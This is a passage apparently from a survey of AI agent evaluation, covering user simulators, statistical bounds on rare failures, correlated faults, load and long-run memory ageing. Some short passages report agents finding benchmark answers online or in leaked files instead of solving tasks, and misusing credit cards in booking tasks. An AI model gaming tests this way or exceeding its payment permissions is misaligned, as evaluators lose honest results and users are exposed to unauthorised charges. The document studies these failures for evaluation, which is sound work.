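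Seshadri and colleagues also tested how well one simulator represents different people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and had them complete shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. AAVE stands for African American Vernacular English.

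| Participants | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

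For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate almost exactly matched the simulated one, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. The simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Across all American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those it had completed in three out of five simulated runs.

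Part of this pattern may be a statistical effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks were probably in the hardest group by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in another set of simulated runs too. This doesn't explain the difference between the American groups, because both drew on the same tasks.

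Changing the prompt made the simulation more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Making the simulator less polite cut the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the match by 8.6 points.

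### Users rebuilt from recorded sessions

One response to these problems is to build the simulator from records of real people, as *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) does for coding agents. A recording can't just be replayed with a new agent. For example, if the original user objected because the agent saved a change too early, the objection doesn't apply to an agent that waited.

*SWE-WhatIf* extracts the user's aims from the recording, along with the criteria for satisfying each aim and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. For example, a user may want the agent to fix a bug without skipping the failing test, and may ask for a new test only after the fix works. After each turn by the new agent, a model checks these criteria and conditions, updates the list of aims, and writes the next message in the original user's style.

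Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 recorded sessions. A judge model rated how similar each simulated reply was to the real one, and the method averaged 53.2 out of 100, against 51.3 for the best alternative. When the simulator wrote three replies in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4, respectively.

A more informative test used two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A faithful simulator should favour the second agent. The score for each run combined success and the user's effort:

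score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed nine simulated messages, when the real user had sent four, would score 40%. With *SWE-WhatIf*, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With the three other simulators, it won 50.6% to 55.6%, too close to 50% to rule out chance.

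One of those three was the simulator from *SWE-Together* (2026). It also draws on recorded sessions, but it sends the user's messages largely in their original form and order. In its own evaluation, four annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close to guessing. Yet in 96.1% of its runs in the trial by Kim and colleagues, the simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

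*SWE-WhatIf* has its own weaknesses. In 52.2% of its runs, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. The paper also assumes that people accepted whatever they didn't complain about. Sixteen developers read simulations of themselves and rated 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

Developers can also train a user simulator on human conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with such a simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Those nine users were also models, so the result does not show how the agents would do with people.

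### Planting faults in simulated users

Measures of realism also need checking. To test them, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work, stop early or favour one agent. A sound measure should score these users lower than the originals.

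Three earlier sets of measures detected five, six and six of the ten faults, while the researchers' own set detected all ten. Their result is less impressive because they chose the faults themselves and because a set counts as detecting a fault if any one of its measures drops reliably. When they used their best measure to tell individual faulty conversations from sound ones, it ranked the sound one higher only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

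When tested on whole groups of conversations, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index ranked the sound group above the faulty one between 44% and 61% of the time, depending on the fault and how many conversations had it. A high behavioural score is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user will reject bad work. The conversations were long sessions in which people built apps, games and documents, so the index may work better for the customer-service calls it was designed on.

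A fault can make a simulator look more realistic. Simulated users without the fault talked for longer than real people did, so when the fault cut conversations short, the averages moved closer to the human ones, even though the affected users had stopped before checking the work.

### Estimating, ranking and finding faults

How realistic a simulated user has to be depends on what the test is for. Estimating an agent's success rate requires the most realism, because any difference between simulated and real outcomes becomes an error in the estimate. The simulator has to produce the same success rate as real users for each type of task and each group of customers, even if it doesn't write like a person.

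Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks, including easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of all tasks with the simulator, and on 60 of those tasks its success rate is 12 points lower with people than with the simulator. The corrected estimate is 66%. If the two outcomes differ on a third of the 60 tasks, the correction has a standard error of about seven points, so the estimate is still imprecise. The correction also applies only to people like those who took part.

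A simulator can rank agents correctly even if it misestimates their success rates. If it adds 12 points to every agent's rate, the order stays the same. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users ranked 12 search systems in fairly close agreement with a ranking by the US standards institute NIST. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.66. In a related comparison, a model that judged the search results without playing any particular person did about as well as the simulated users (0.79 against 0.72). *SimEval-IR* (2026), also on search, found only a moderate link between realism and good rankings, with pooled correlations of at most 0.43 in absolute value.

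Agents that hold conversations are harder to rank, because the simulator's error can differ from one agent to another. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a user who asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other only gave instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Of six simulators, the one that behaved most like real users overall reproduced the reference ranking of nine agents less accurately (τ = 0.44) than the best simulator did (τ = 0.67). The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but the same model classified the real and simulated reactions, which may have raised the agreement.

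The ranking can also depend on how users present their requests. When Kim and colleagues split their tasks by how detailed the opening request was, GPT-6 Sol came first on the 26 detailed ones and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 32 brief ones. The top model could therefore depend on whether a simulator states everything at once. Each model attempted each task only once, so these rankings are uncertain. Over all 58 tasks, the ranking of five models had a τ of 0.80 with one based on real users. The *SWE-Together* leaderboard had a τ of 0.60, which with five models means that it ordered one more pair differently from the real-user ranking.

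A simulated conversation that exposes an agent's fault must be one a real customer could have had, but it doesn't have to be common. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses *StressSim* to search for such conversations. For each task, a program repeatedly rewrites the simulated user's tactics and keeps the versions that make the agent fail most. The user may reveal information late or press the agent on unresolved points. A conversation counts only if judge models find that the user supplied all the necessary information, stayed consistent and kept pursuing the original goal.

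On 50 *τ-bench* shop tasks, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58.8% of attempts with the standard simulated user and 38.4% with *StressSim*. Its pass^4 fell from 32% to 10%. Difficult users written by hand were less effective at making the agent fail, and an emotional one even raised its pass^4 to 39%. The 10% does not estimate performance with ordinary customers, because *StressSim* tailored each user to the agent's weaknesses. But a developer can use the failed conversations to correct the agent without knowing how common such customers are.

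## Rare failures and production scale

*StressSim* searches for failures. One failed conversation is enough to show that an agent has a fault, but successful conversations are much weaker evidence that it has none. An agent that passes every test may still fail once in a thousand tasks, which would mean about a thousand failures for a company that gives it a million tasks a year. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear software worked out decades ago which failure rates a test record without failures can rule out, and their arithmetic applies to learned agents almost unchanged.

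### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record very unlikely, so an evaluator who has one can reject high values of p. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

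| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 165 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

An agent that passed each of the 165 original *τ-bench* tasks once could therefore still fail 18,000 times in a million. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost some $183,000 at 61 cents each. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 474,000 runs.

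*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The number of miles they must drive without a failure is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence required and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

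Measuring a failure rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The relative error of the estimate is about 1.96/√x, where x is the number of failures observed, so an evaluator needs about 96 failures to get within 20% of the true rate. For the cars, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks, it would take 9.6 million tasks, and a more reliable agent would need even more.

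Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the other end, with the chance of at least one failure in n inputs:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 100,000, a test of 165 tasks has about a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. In a million tasks, the fault is almost certain to appear (99.995%). Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure of one such system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. A shop's agent doesn't have to be that reliable, but a company may well want it to charge the wrong customer much less often than 1.8% of the time.

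Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has not yet failed will go on working. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of t more hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula also works approximately with tasks in place of hours. After 165 tasks without a failure, the agent has a 50% chance of completing the next 165 without one, but only a 1.6% chance of completing the next 10,000.

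Developers rarely start with no knowledge of a system's safety, which is a fair objection to calculations that assume they do. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence before testing. The better question is how much the test miles add to that confidence. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

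Littlewood and Strigini examined one source of such confidence, a good record with earlier products. If all of a developer's last n products met their target, and the developer has no other information, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five versions of an agent that met their target, the chance that the sixth will would be 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the sixth resembles the others, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

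A repair can introduce a new fault, so successes before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired version. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes more testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

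All these bounds hold only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks in use. The *τ-bench* tasks are not, because the benchmark's designers wrote them. The 1.8% therefore applies, strictly, to a hypothetical population of similar tasks, and real customers may bring harder ones.

### Running the same tasks again

Writing new tasks is slow, so an evaluator may prefer to run the existing ones repeatedly. Running 165 tasks eight times each gives 1,320 results. If these were all independent successes, the bound would fall to 0.23%. But the eight runs of one task share the same request, database and rules, so an agent that succeeds once will probably succeed again.

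Let T be the number of tasks, k the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same task. ρ is 0 if one result is no guide to the other and 1 if the two always agree. The number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

effective runs = T × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1,320 / 4.5, or about 293. The bound is then roughly 1%, more than four times the figure that ignores correlation. The formula is exact for the precision of an average but only approximate for a bound. More repetition hardly helps, because the effective number approaches T/ρ as k grows and can never exceed 330 with these 165 tasks.

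An evaluator can calculate ρ from the average success rate, m, and pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row:

ρ = (pass^2 − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

The two invented agents from the first section both average 80%. The one that always succeeds on half its tasks has a pass^2 of 68%, which gives a ρ of 0.25. The one that is equally likely to fail on any task has a ρ of 0. The formula gives 0/0 for an agent with a perfect record, so an evaluator who wants to know how much evidence that record provides has to use a ρ estimated from other agents or guess it.

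Rare failures make the problem worse because they may depend entirely on the situation. Suppose an agent always fails when a customer has two accounts under one email address, and one customer in 2,000 does. If none of the 165 tasks includes such a customer, repeating them a thousand times won't reveal the fault. A random sample of 165 customers would include one about 8% of the time, and a sample of 1,320 about 48% of the time. For such faults, 1,320 different tasks are far more useful than 165 tasks run eight times.

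Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, build this into their statistics. They run each task in its original form and in altered versions, score how similar the outputs are to one another, and average the scores within the task. They estimate uncertainty from the spread between tasks, so eight runs of one task count as one observation, and precision depends on the number of tasks.

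They also offer a formal test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but it is less useful because a single pair of mismatched outputs already disproves perfect consistency. The more practical result is from their experiments on coding, data and function-calling tasks, where agents that coped with reworded requests were often brittle when the task's environment changed, for example when the researchers renamed variables or reordered database columns.

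### When the test itself is wrong

Counting failures also depends on the test marking every run correctly. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 52%. The best agent on the page scores 58.8%, so it must pass some of the faulty tasks, but results on those tasks are not good evidence of what an agent did. Dropping them leaves 26 tasks, and an agent that passes all 26 could still have a failure rate of almost 11%.

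Marking errors limit a large test by hiding real failures and adding false ones. If the checking program misses half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 165 apparent successes is about 3.6%, not 1.8%. In 300,000 runs, an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks will fail about three times. A checking program that wrongly rejects one good run in 1,000 will add about 300 false failures, and somebody will have to read every reported failure to find the three real ones.

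So adding more runs eventually stops helping. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, observe that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test software and how results are judged then matter more than the number of runs.

Agents can also pass a task without doing it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. The paper's inspection of logs also found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

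Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports finding and closing three such leaks in its own set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of research and office tasks for a general assistant. The agent could open a file containing the correct answer, the names of its folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and it could find copies of the answers online. The tracker also reports that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, so the old scores were too high in some places and too low in others.

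Harness and marking faults can change what researchers conclude from a whole benchmark. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after the researchers ran the model in a different harness and corrected a few marking errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved.

Answers can also leak into a model's training data. Raj and colleagues cite success rates of about 77% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench in February 2026 and 36% on *SWE-bench-Live*, a version with continually updated tasks. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks rather than leakage.

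### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency and robustness scores appeared earlier, wanted to describe reliability more fully than a success rate does. They defined twelve measures in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The last column gives the range of scores for each group across the 15 agents on the tracker, with 1 as the best score.

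| Group | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Success with tool faults, altered interfaces and reworded requests, relative to normal success | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | 0.43–0.84 |
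| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm could follow | 0.77–1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks five times under the same conditions. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each request, made tool calls fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats in the tool interfaces. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then checked for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking or a wrong refund.

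The first version of the consistency measure mistakenly gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same result. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs got 0 for that task, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the tracker now uses the corrected formula.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The most reliable agent on the tracker scores 0.87 for reliability and completes 74.6% of its tasks, while the most accurate agent scores 0.85 and completes 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

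The same table shows that reliability and accuracy are clearly related. The six most reliable agents all complete more than 66% of their tasks, and none of the other nine completes more than 62.2%. Much of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, because weak agents tend to be confident about tasks that they fail. The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is stronger within particular measures. Agents have become better at matching their average confidence to their success rate, but their consistency has improved little, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

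Most of the agents also handled the injected faults well, and eight of the 15 did at least as well with faults as without. This seems to conflict with *AgentRobustBench*, where a runtime error lowered scores by about 30 points, but that benchmark tested mostly small open models and the error always occurred on the first call. Rewording a request did more harm than the injected faults, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96.

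Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because rare, severe violations would disappear in it. They calculate it as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The formula can hide the same thing. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99, although at a million tasks this means 10,000 severe violations. The industries that served as models set much stricter limits, such as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours in aviation. Five runs of 191 tasks can't show that an agent comes anywhere near such a limit. They are better suited to finding agents that are plainly too unreliable to use.

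### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A run that ends in success or failure provides very little information about rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test query by estimating how close the model came to failing. The chance that a given query produces a particular unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. It may be one in a million for a query whose every observed response was harmless. The method has four steps:

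1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query.
2. Rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds.
3. Fit the curve −log Q(n) = c / nᵏ to the ten highest probabilities, which gives the constants c and k.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its previous value, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.67 at one query in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though the test of 1,000 queries would very probably have shown no failures.

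Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the queries instead of analyzing the extreme ones, underestimated it in 72%.

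The forecast holds only if queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover drift. The attackers in this experiment did not adapt to the model's responses, but real attackers might. The curve must also keep its shape beyond the test, and it is based on only ten values. Jones and colleagues could check the shape only up to 90,000 queries, on models from 2024, and they note that deployed models process billions of queries a day.

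Cost is another obstacle for agents. In most of these experiments, the researchers read the probability of one known sentence directly from the model in a single pass. An agent can reach a wrong refund through many different conversations, so a developer would usually have to run the task repeatedly and count the failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs about once in 10,000 conversations. Running that many conversations for each of 1,000 tasks, at 61 cents a conversation, would cost about $6 million. The method is more practical for a single risky step, such as whether the model calls the refund tool at a given point in a fixed conversation.

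### Faults that every copy shares

Many failures at scale increase in proportion to the number of tasks. If an agent fails in 1% of tasks, ten times as many tasks will produce ten times as many failures. Other failures happen only when many sessions run at once, so even a large number of separate tests would miss them.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 1% of them fail. If failures are independent, the daily number will be about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. But every session uses the same model, instructions and tools, so their failures can be correlated. A correlation of only 0.01 between the outcomes of any two sessions raises the standard deviation to about 100. The average is unchanged, but the company has to expect days with 300 failures. A reworded tool description could make every copy of the model fail on the same morning, whereas a thousand human employees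 would not all misread it in the same way.

Shared faults also make it less effective to have a second agent check the first. If each misses 1% of problems independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe a test of the independence assumption in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

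Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even if the programmers never influence one another. Some inputs are simply harder. Let d be the chance that a version fails on a given input. The chance that two versions both fail is then

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

Suppose 1% of requests are hard, and two agents each fail on 50% of the hard requests and 0.5% of the rest. Each agent then fails on about 1% of requests overall. Even if their failures are independent on any given request, both agents will fail on about 1 request in 400, not the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

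Different people wrote these programs, but copies of one language model share their weights and training, so their failures probably overlap even more. A checker built on a different model should be safer, but an operator can't easily confirm this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the pair for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, yet joint failures would be about a thousand times as frequent as if the versions failed independently.

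A good operating record across many copies of a system also doesn't rule out a fault that all the copies share. Littlewood and Strigini cite the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Load and rate limits

An agent tested alone will rarely use up a tool's capacity. Suppose a booking service accepts 100 calls per second, and each task takes four calls. The service can accept all 80 calls per second from 20 tasks per second, but at 30 tasks per second it receives 120 calls and rejects 20 of them.

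If each agent retries a rejected call one second later, the service receives 140 calls in the next second and rejects 40. By the tenth second it receives 300 and rejects 200. The retries have raised the share of rejected calls from one in six to two in three. Immediate retries, which *AgentRobustBench* rewards, do little harm when one agent makes them but can overload a service when thousands do. The usual remedy is for the harness to make each agent wait longer after every rejection, by a partly random amount, and to limit how many tasks start at once.

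During an overload or an outage, three attempts in a row at the same call may all fail, and so may the attempts in every other session. Faults introduced independently at random don't reproduce this. If 20% of calls fail independently, three attempts in a row fail only 0.8% of the time. A good score with scattered faults is therefore weak evidence that a service would survive a burst of them.

Load may also affect the model's output. Rabanser and colleagues ran models at their least random setting where the providers allowed it, but the results still varied between runs. One possible cause they list is the number of requests a server processes together, which can change how it rounds numbers. An agent might therefore behave slightly differently at busy times, although they did not measure this effect separately.

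### Pairs of users

Earlier, Ana's agent and Ben's agent both booked the last seat on a flight. Neither agent would have failed alone, so the chance of such a collision depends on the number of pairs of users. Among N users there are

N × (N − 1) / 2

pairs. Five users form ten pairs, and 10,000 users form about 50 million. Suppose that on any day, two particular users have a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the same record at the same moment. With five users, this will happen about once in a million days. With 10,000 users, it will happen about five times a day. The number of users has grown 2,000-fold and the number of collisions about 5-million-fold.

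This is the worst case, since it assumes that any two users can collide. Suppose instead that users work in separate teams of five and share records only within their team. Then 10,000 users form only 20,000 relevant pairs, and collisions grow in proportion to the number of users. The number of collisions therefore depends on the service's design as well as its size. A pool of saved experience that everybody shares creates many more possible interactions than a separate store for each team.

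Agents may also interact through channels that nobody designed. For example, if two sessions share a temporary folder, one agent might act on a note that the other left there.

The growth in pairs can help a tester. A thousand simulated customers using one database at the same time form 499,500 pairs, and the run would cost about $610 at the price of the original shop test. With the odds above, it would reveal a collision only about 5% of the time. A tester can raise that chance by sending all the customers to the same few flights.

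## Multi-year lifetimes

A thousand simulated customers can send an agent a year's worth of requests in one afternoon, but such a test leaves out the changes that happen over a real year. During that afternoon, the agent's notes don't go out of date, nobody replaces its model, and the company's rules and staff stay the same. A company that plans to run an agent for five years needs to know how such changes affect it well before the five years are over.

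### Skipping the idle hours

Much of an office agent's calendar is empty, because nobody writes to it at night or at weekends. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, present test software that skips this waiting. While the agent, a tool or a background job is working, simulated time passes at the speed of real time. When nothing is running, the clock jumps to the next scheduled event. They trace one working day in *MetaClaw*, a benchmark with 346 rounds of office work over 30 workdays:

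1. The sixth workday starts at 10:00, and the agent works through ten rounds in real time.
2. With nothing left to do, the clock jumps 15.6 hours to 02:00. This takes one real second.
3. The memory system runs its nightly consolidation, which condenses eight saved facts into three entries. The clock runs normally during this job.
4. The clock jumps another eight hours to the next morning, when the harness prompts the agent to save the previous day's main facts and starts a new session.

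Across 100 runs, the 40 calendar days of the benchmark took a median of 5.9 hours.

This works only if the agent and its environment use the same simulated clock. The original *MetaClaw* wrote simulated dates into the prompts, so the memory software still used the computer's real clock. In a six-hour run, a job set for 02:00 would run at most once instead of every simulated night. Notes written weeks apart in simulated time would carry the same date, so the agent couldn't use the dates to tell a new address from an old one. Jung and colleagues therefore intercept requests for the system time and return the simulated time to the harness, the memory software and the agent's tools. The simulated clock also has to pause while the agent is working, or a deadline could pass in the middle of a tool call.

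To check that skipping time does not change the results, they ran each of 50 scenarios from *GAIA-2* seven times on the original software and seven times on *SCLATE* with time jumps. In *GAIA-2*, new events can arrive while the agent is working. The success rates overlapped, and runs on different software disagreed about as often as repeated runs on the same software. This is good evidence for short scenarios, one of which lasts 334 simulated seconds.

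However, a simulation can skip only the time an agent spends waiting. If an agent is busy for a share b of the time, the largest possible speed-up is 1/b. The *MetaClaw* agents were busy for less than 1% of the calendar time. An agent that works 40 hours a week is busy for 40/168, or 24%, of the time, which limits the speed-up to about 4.2. At that rate, five simulated years would take more than 14 months. A tester can shorten this by giving the agent less work per simulated day, but the agent then gains less experience over the five years.

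### What a simulated year contains

*Agentopia* is a simulated society of language-model agents. The original ran 100 agents through ten simulated years, according to *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026). Luo built a smaller version with five agents in one apartment, run by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single consumer graphics card.

A year in this version consists of 52 weekly rounds. In each round, the agents make plans, contact one another, carry out activities and review the week, and then the software settles the results. One year took 33 to 40 hours to run and produced about 4,400 activity records, or two to three per agent per day. By comparison, a support agent that handles a million tasks a year completes 4,400 in less than two days. About 10% of the records had a missing response. Among the solo activities with no missing response, 14% to 18% of the texts were exact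 repeats, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

Even so, the long runs revealed a fault that a short test would have missed. One of the three runs stopped in week 51 because the prompt had become too long for the model to read at once.

The weekly loop doesn't introduce new laws or new versions of the agents' software. In five real years, a company might face a new privacy law, change its booking system and merge with a competitor, and its customers might get used to the agent and start writing to it differently. Test designers can invent such changes, as Huang and colleagues did for *ReScopeBench*, but only the ones they think of. They can also replay real changes from past years, but the model's training data may include their outcomes, and the next five years may bring other kinds of change.

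In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents live in a simulated town with New York's actual weather and real news. They can trade, vote and steal, and they die if they run out of energy. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days with the same rules and starting conditions. The paper describes these days as real time in one place and simulated time in another.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
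|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept accumulating throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes |
| All four models | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

A straight-line projection of the early rise in the mixed town would have predicted far too many crimes. Akkil and colleagues point out that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week and suggest that early signs might predict later outcomes, but five towns are too few to test this. The published results also come from one run per town, although the researchers state that repeated runs had the same general outcome. Survival in an invented town is very different from customer service, so the results don't provide failure rates for a booking agent.

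*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects a 42% fall in task success from 847 simulated workflows, with a median of 127 interactions and synthetic labels for correct answers. The paper's list of limitations refers to "observation windows", but the periods of 3 to 18 months it covers are "equivalent timeframes" in the simulation. The 42% therefore results from the simulation's assumptions and can't be used as a measurement of how agents decline.

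None of these four studies followed an agent working for a real company, so they cannot show how well an agent performs after several years of use.

### Four ways for memory to age

The best controlled evidence about ageing concerns memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present *AgingBench*, which keeps the model's weights fixed and follows what happens to its saved facts. In one of their cases, a user mentions in the fourth session that they are loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. An agent could get this wrong later in four ways:

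- Compression: the memory system shortens its notes and drops the brand.
- Interference: the brand is still in memory, but the agent names the brand that a neighbour likes.
- Revision: the user changes brands, and the agent gives the old one.
- Maintenance: the operator replaces the model that looks after the memory, and the new model loses the entry.

A program generates histories of 50 sessions, with about 122,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total. All the facts to be remembered appear in the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts about other people and new versions of facts that change. To speed up ageing, the designers packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50.

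The test repeats the same questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, so a falling score can't be the result of harder questions. In *MetaClaw*, by contrast, a small Qwen model with no memory system completed 37.4% of the rounds on days 1–20 and 9.2% on days 21–30, but the later days had harder tasks, so the fall is not evidence of ageing.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems. The table shows five of them with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, averaged over 18 histories.

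| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record with a search tool | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Separate facts with a search tool (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Notebook that the model edits after each session | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
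| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The complete record loses nothing, but its search tool increasingly returns the wrong entries. A better model hardly helps, because it can't use entries it never receives. A better model helps much more when it maintains the memory itself. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the notebook lost 76% of the facts instead of 9%.

GPT-6 Luna did best with no memory system. When it received the whole history, it still answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50. But an agent having ten conversations of this length every day would accumulate about 9 million tokens in a year, 20 times the length of the benchmark's longest histories.

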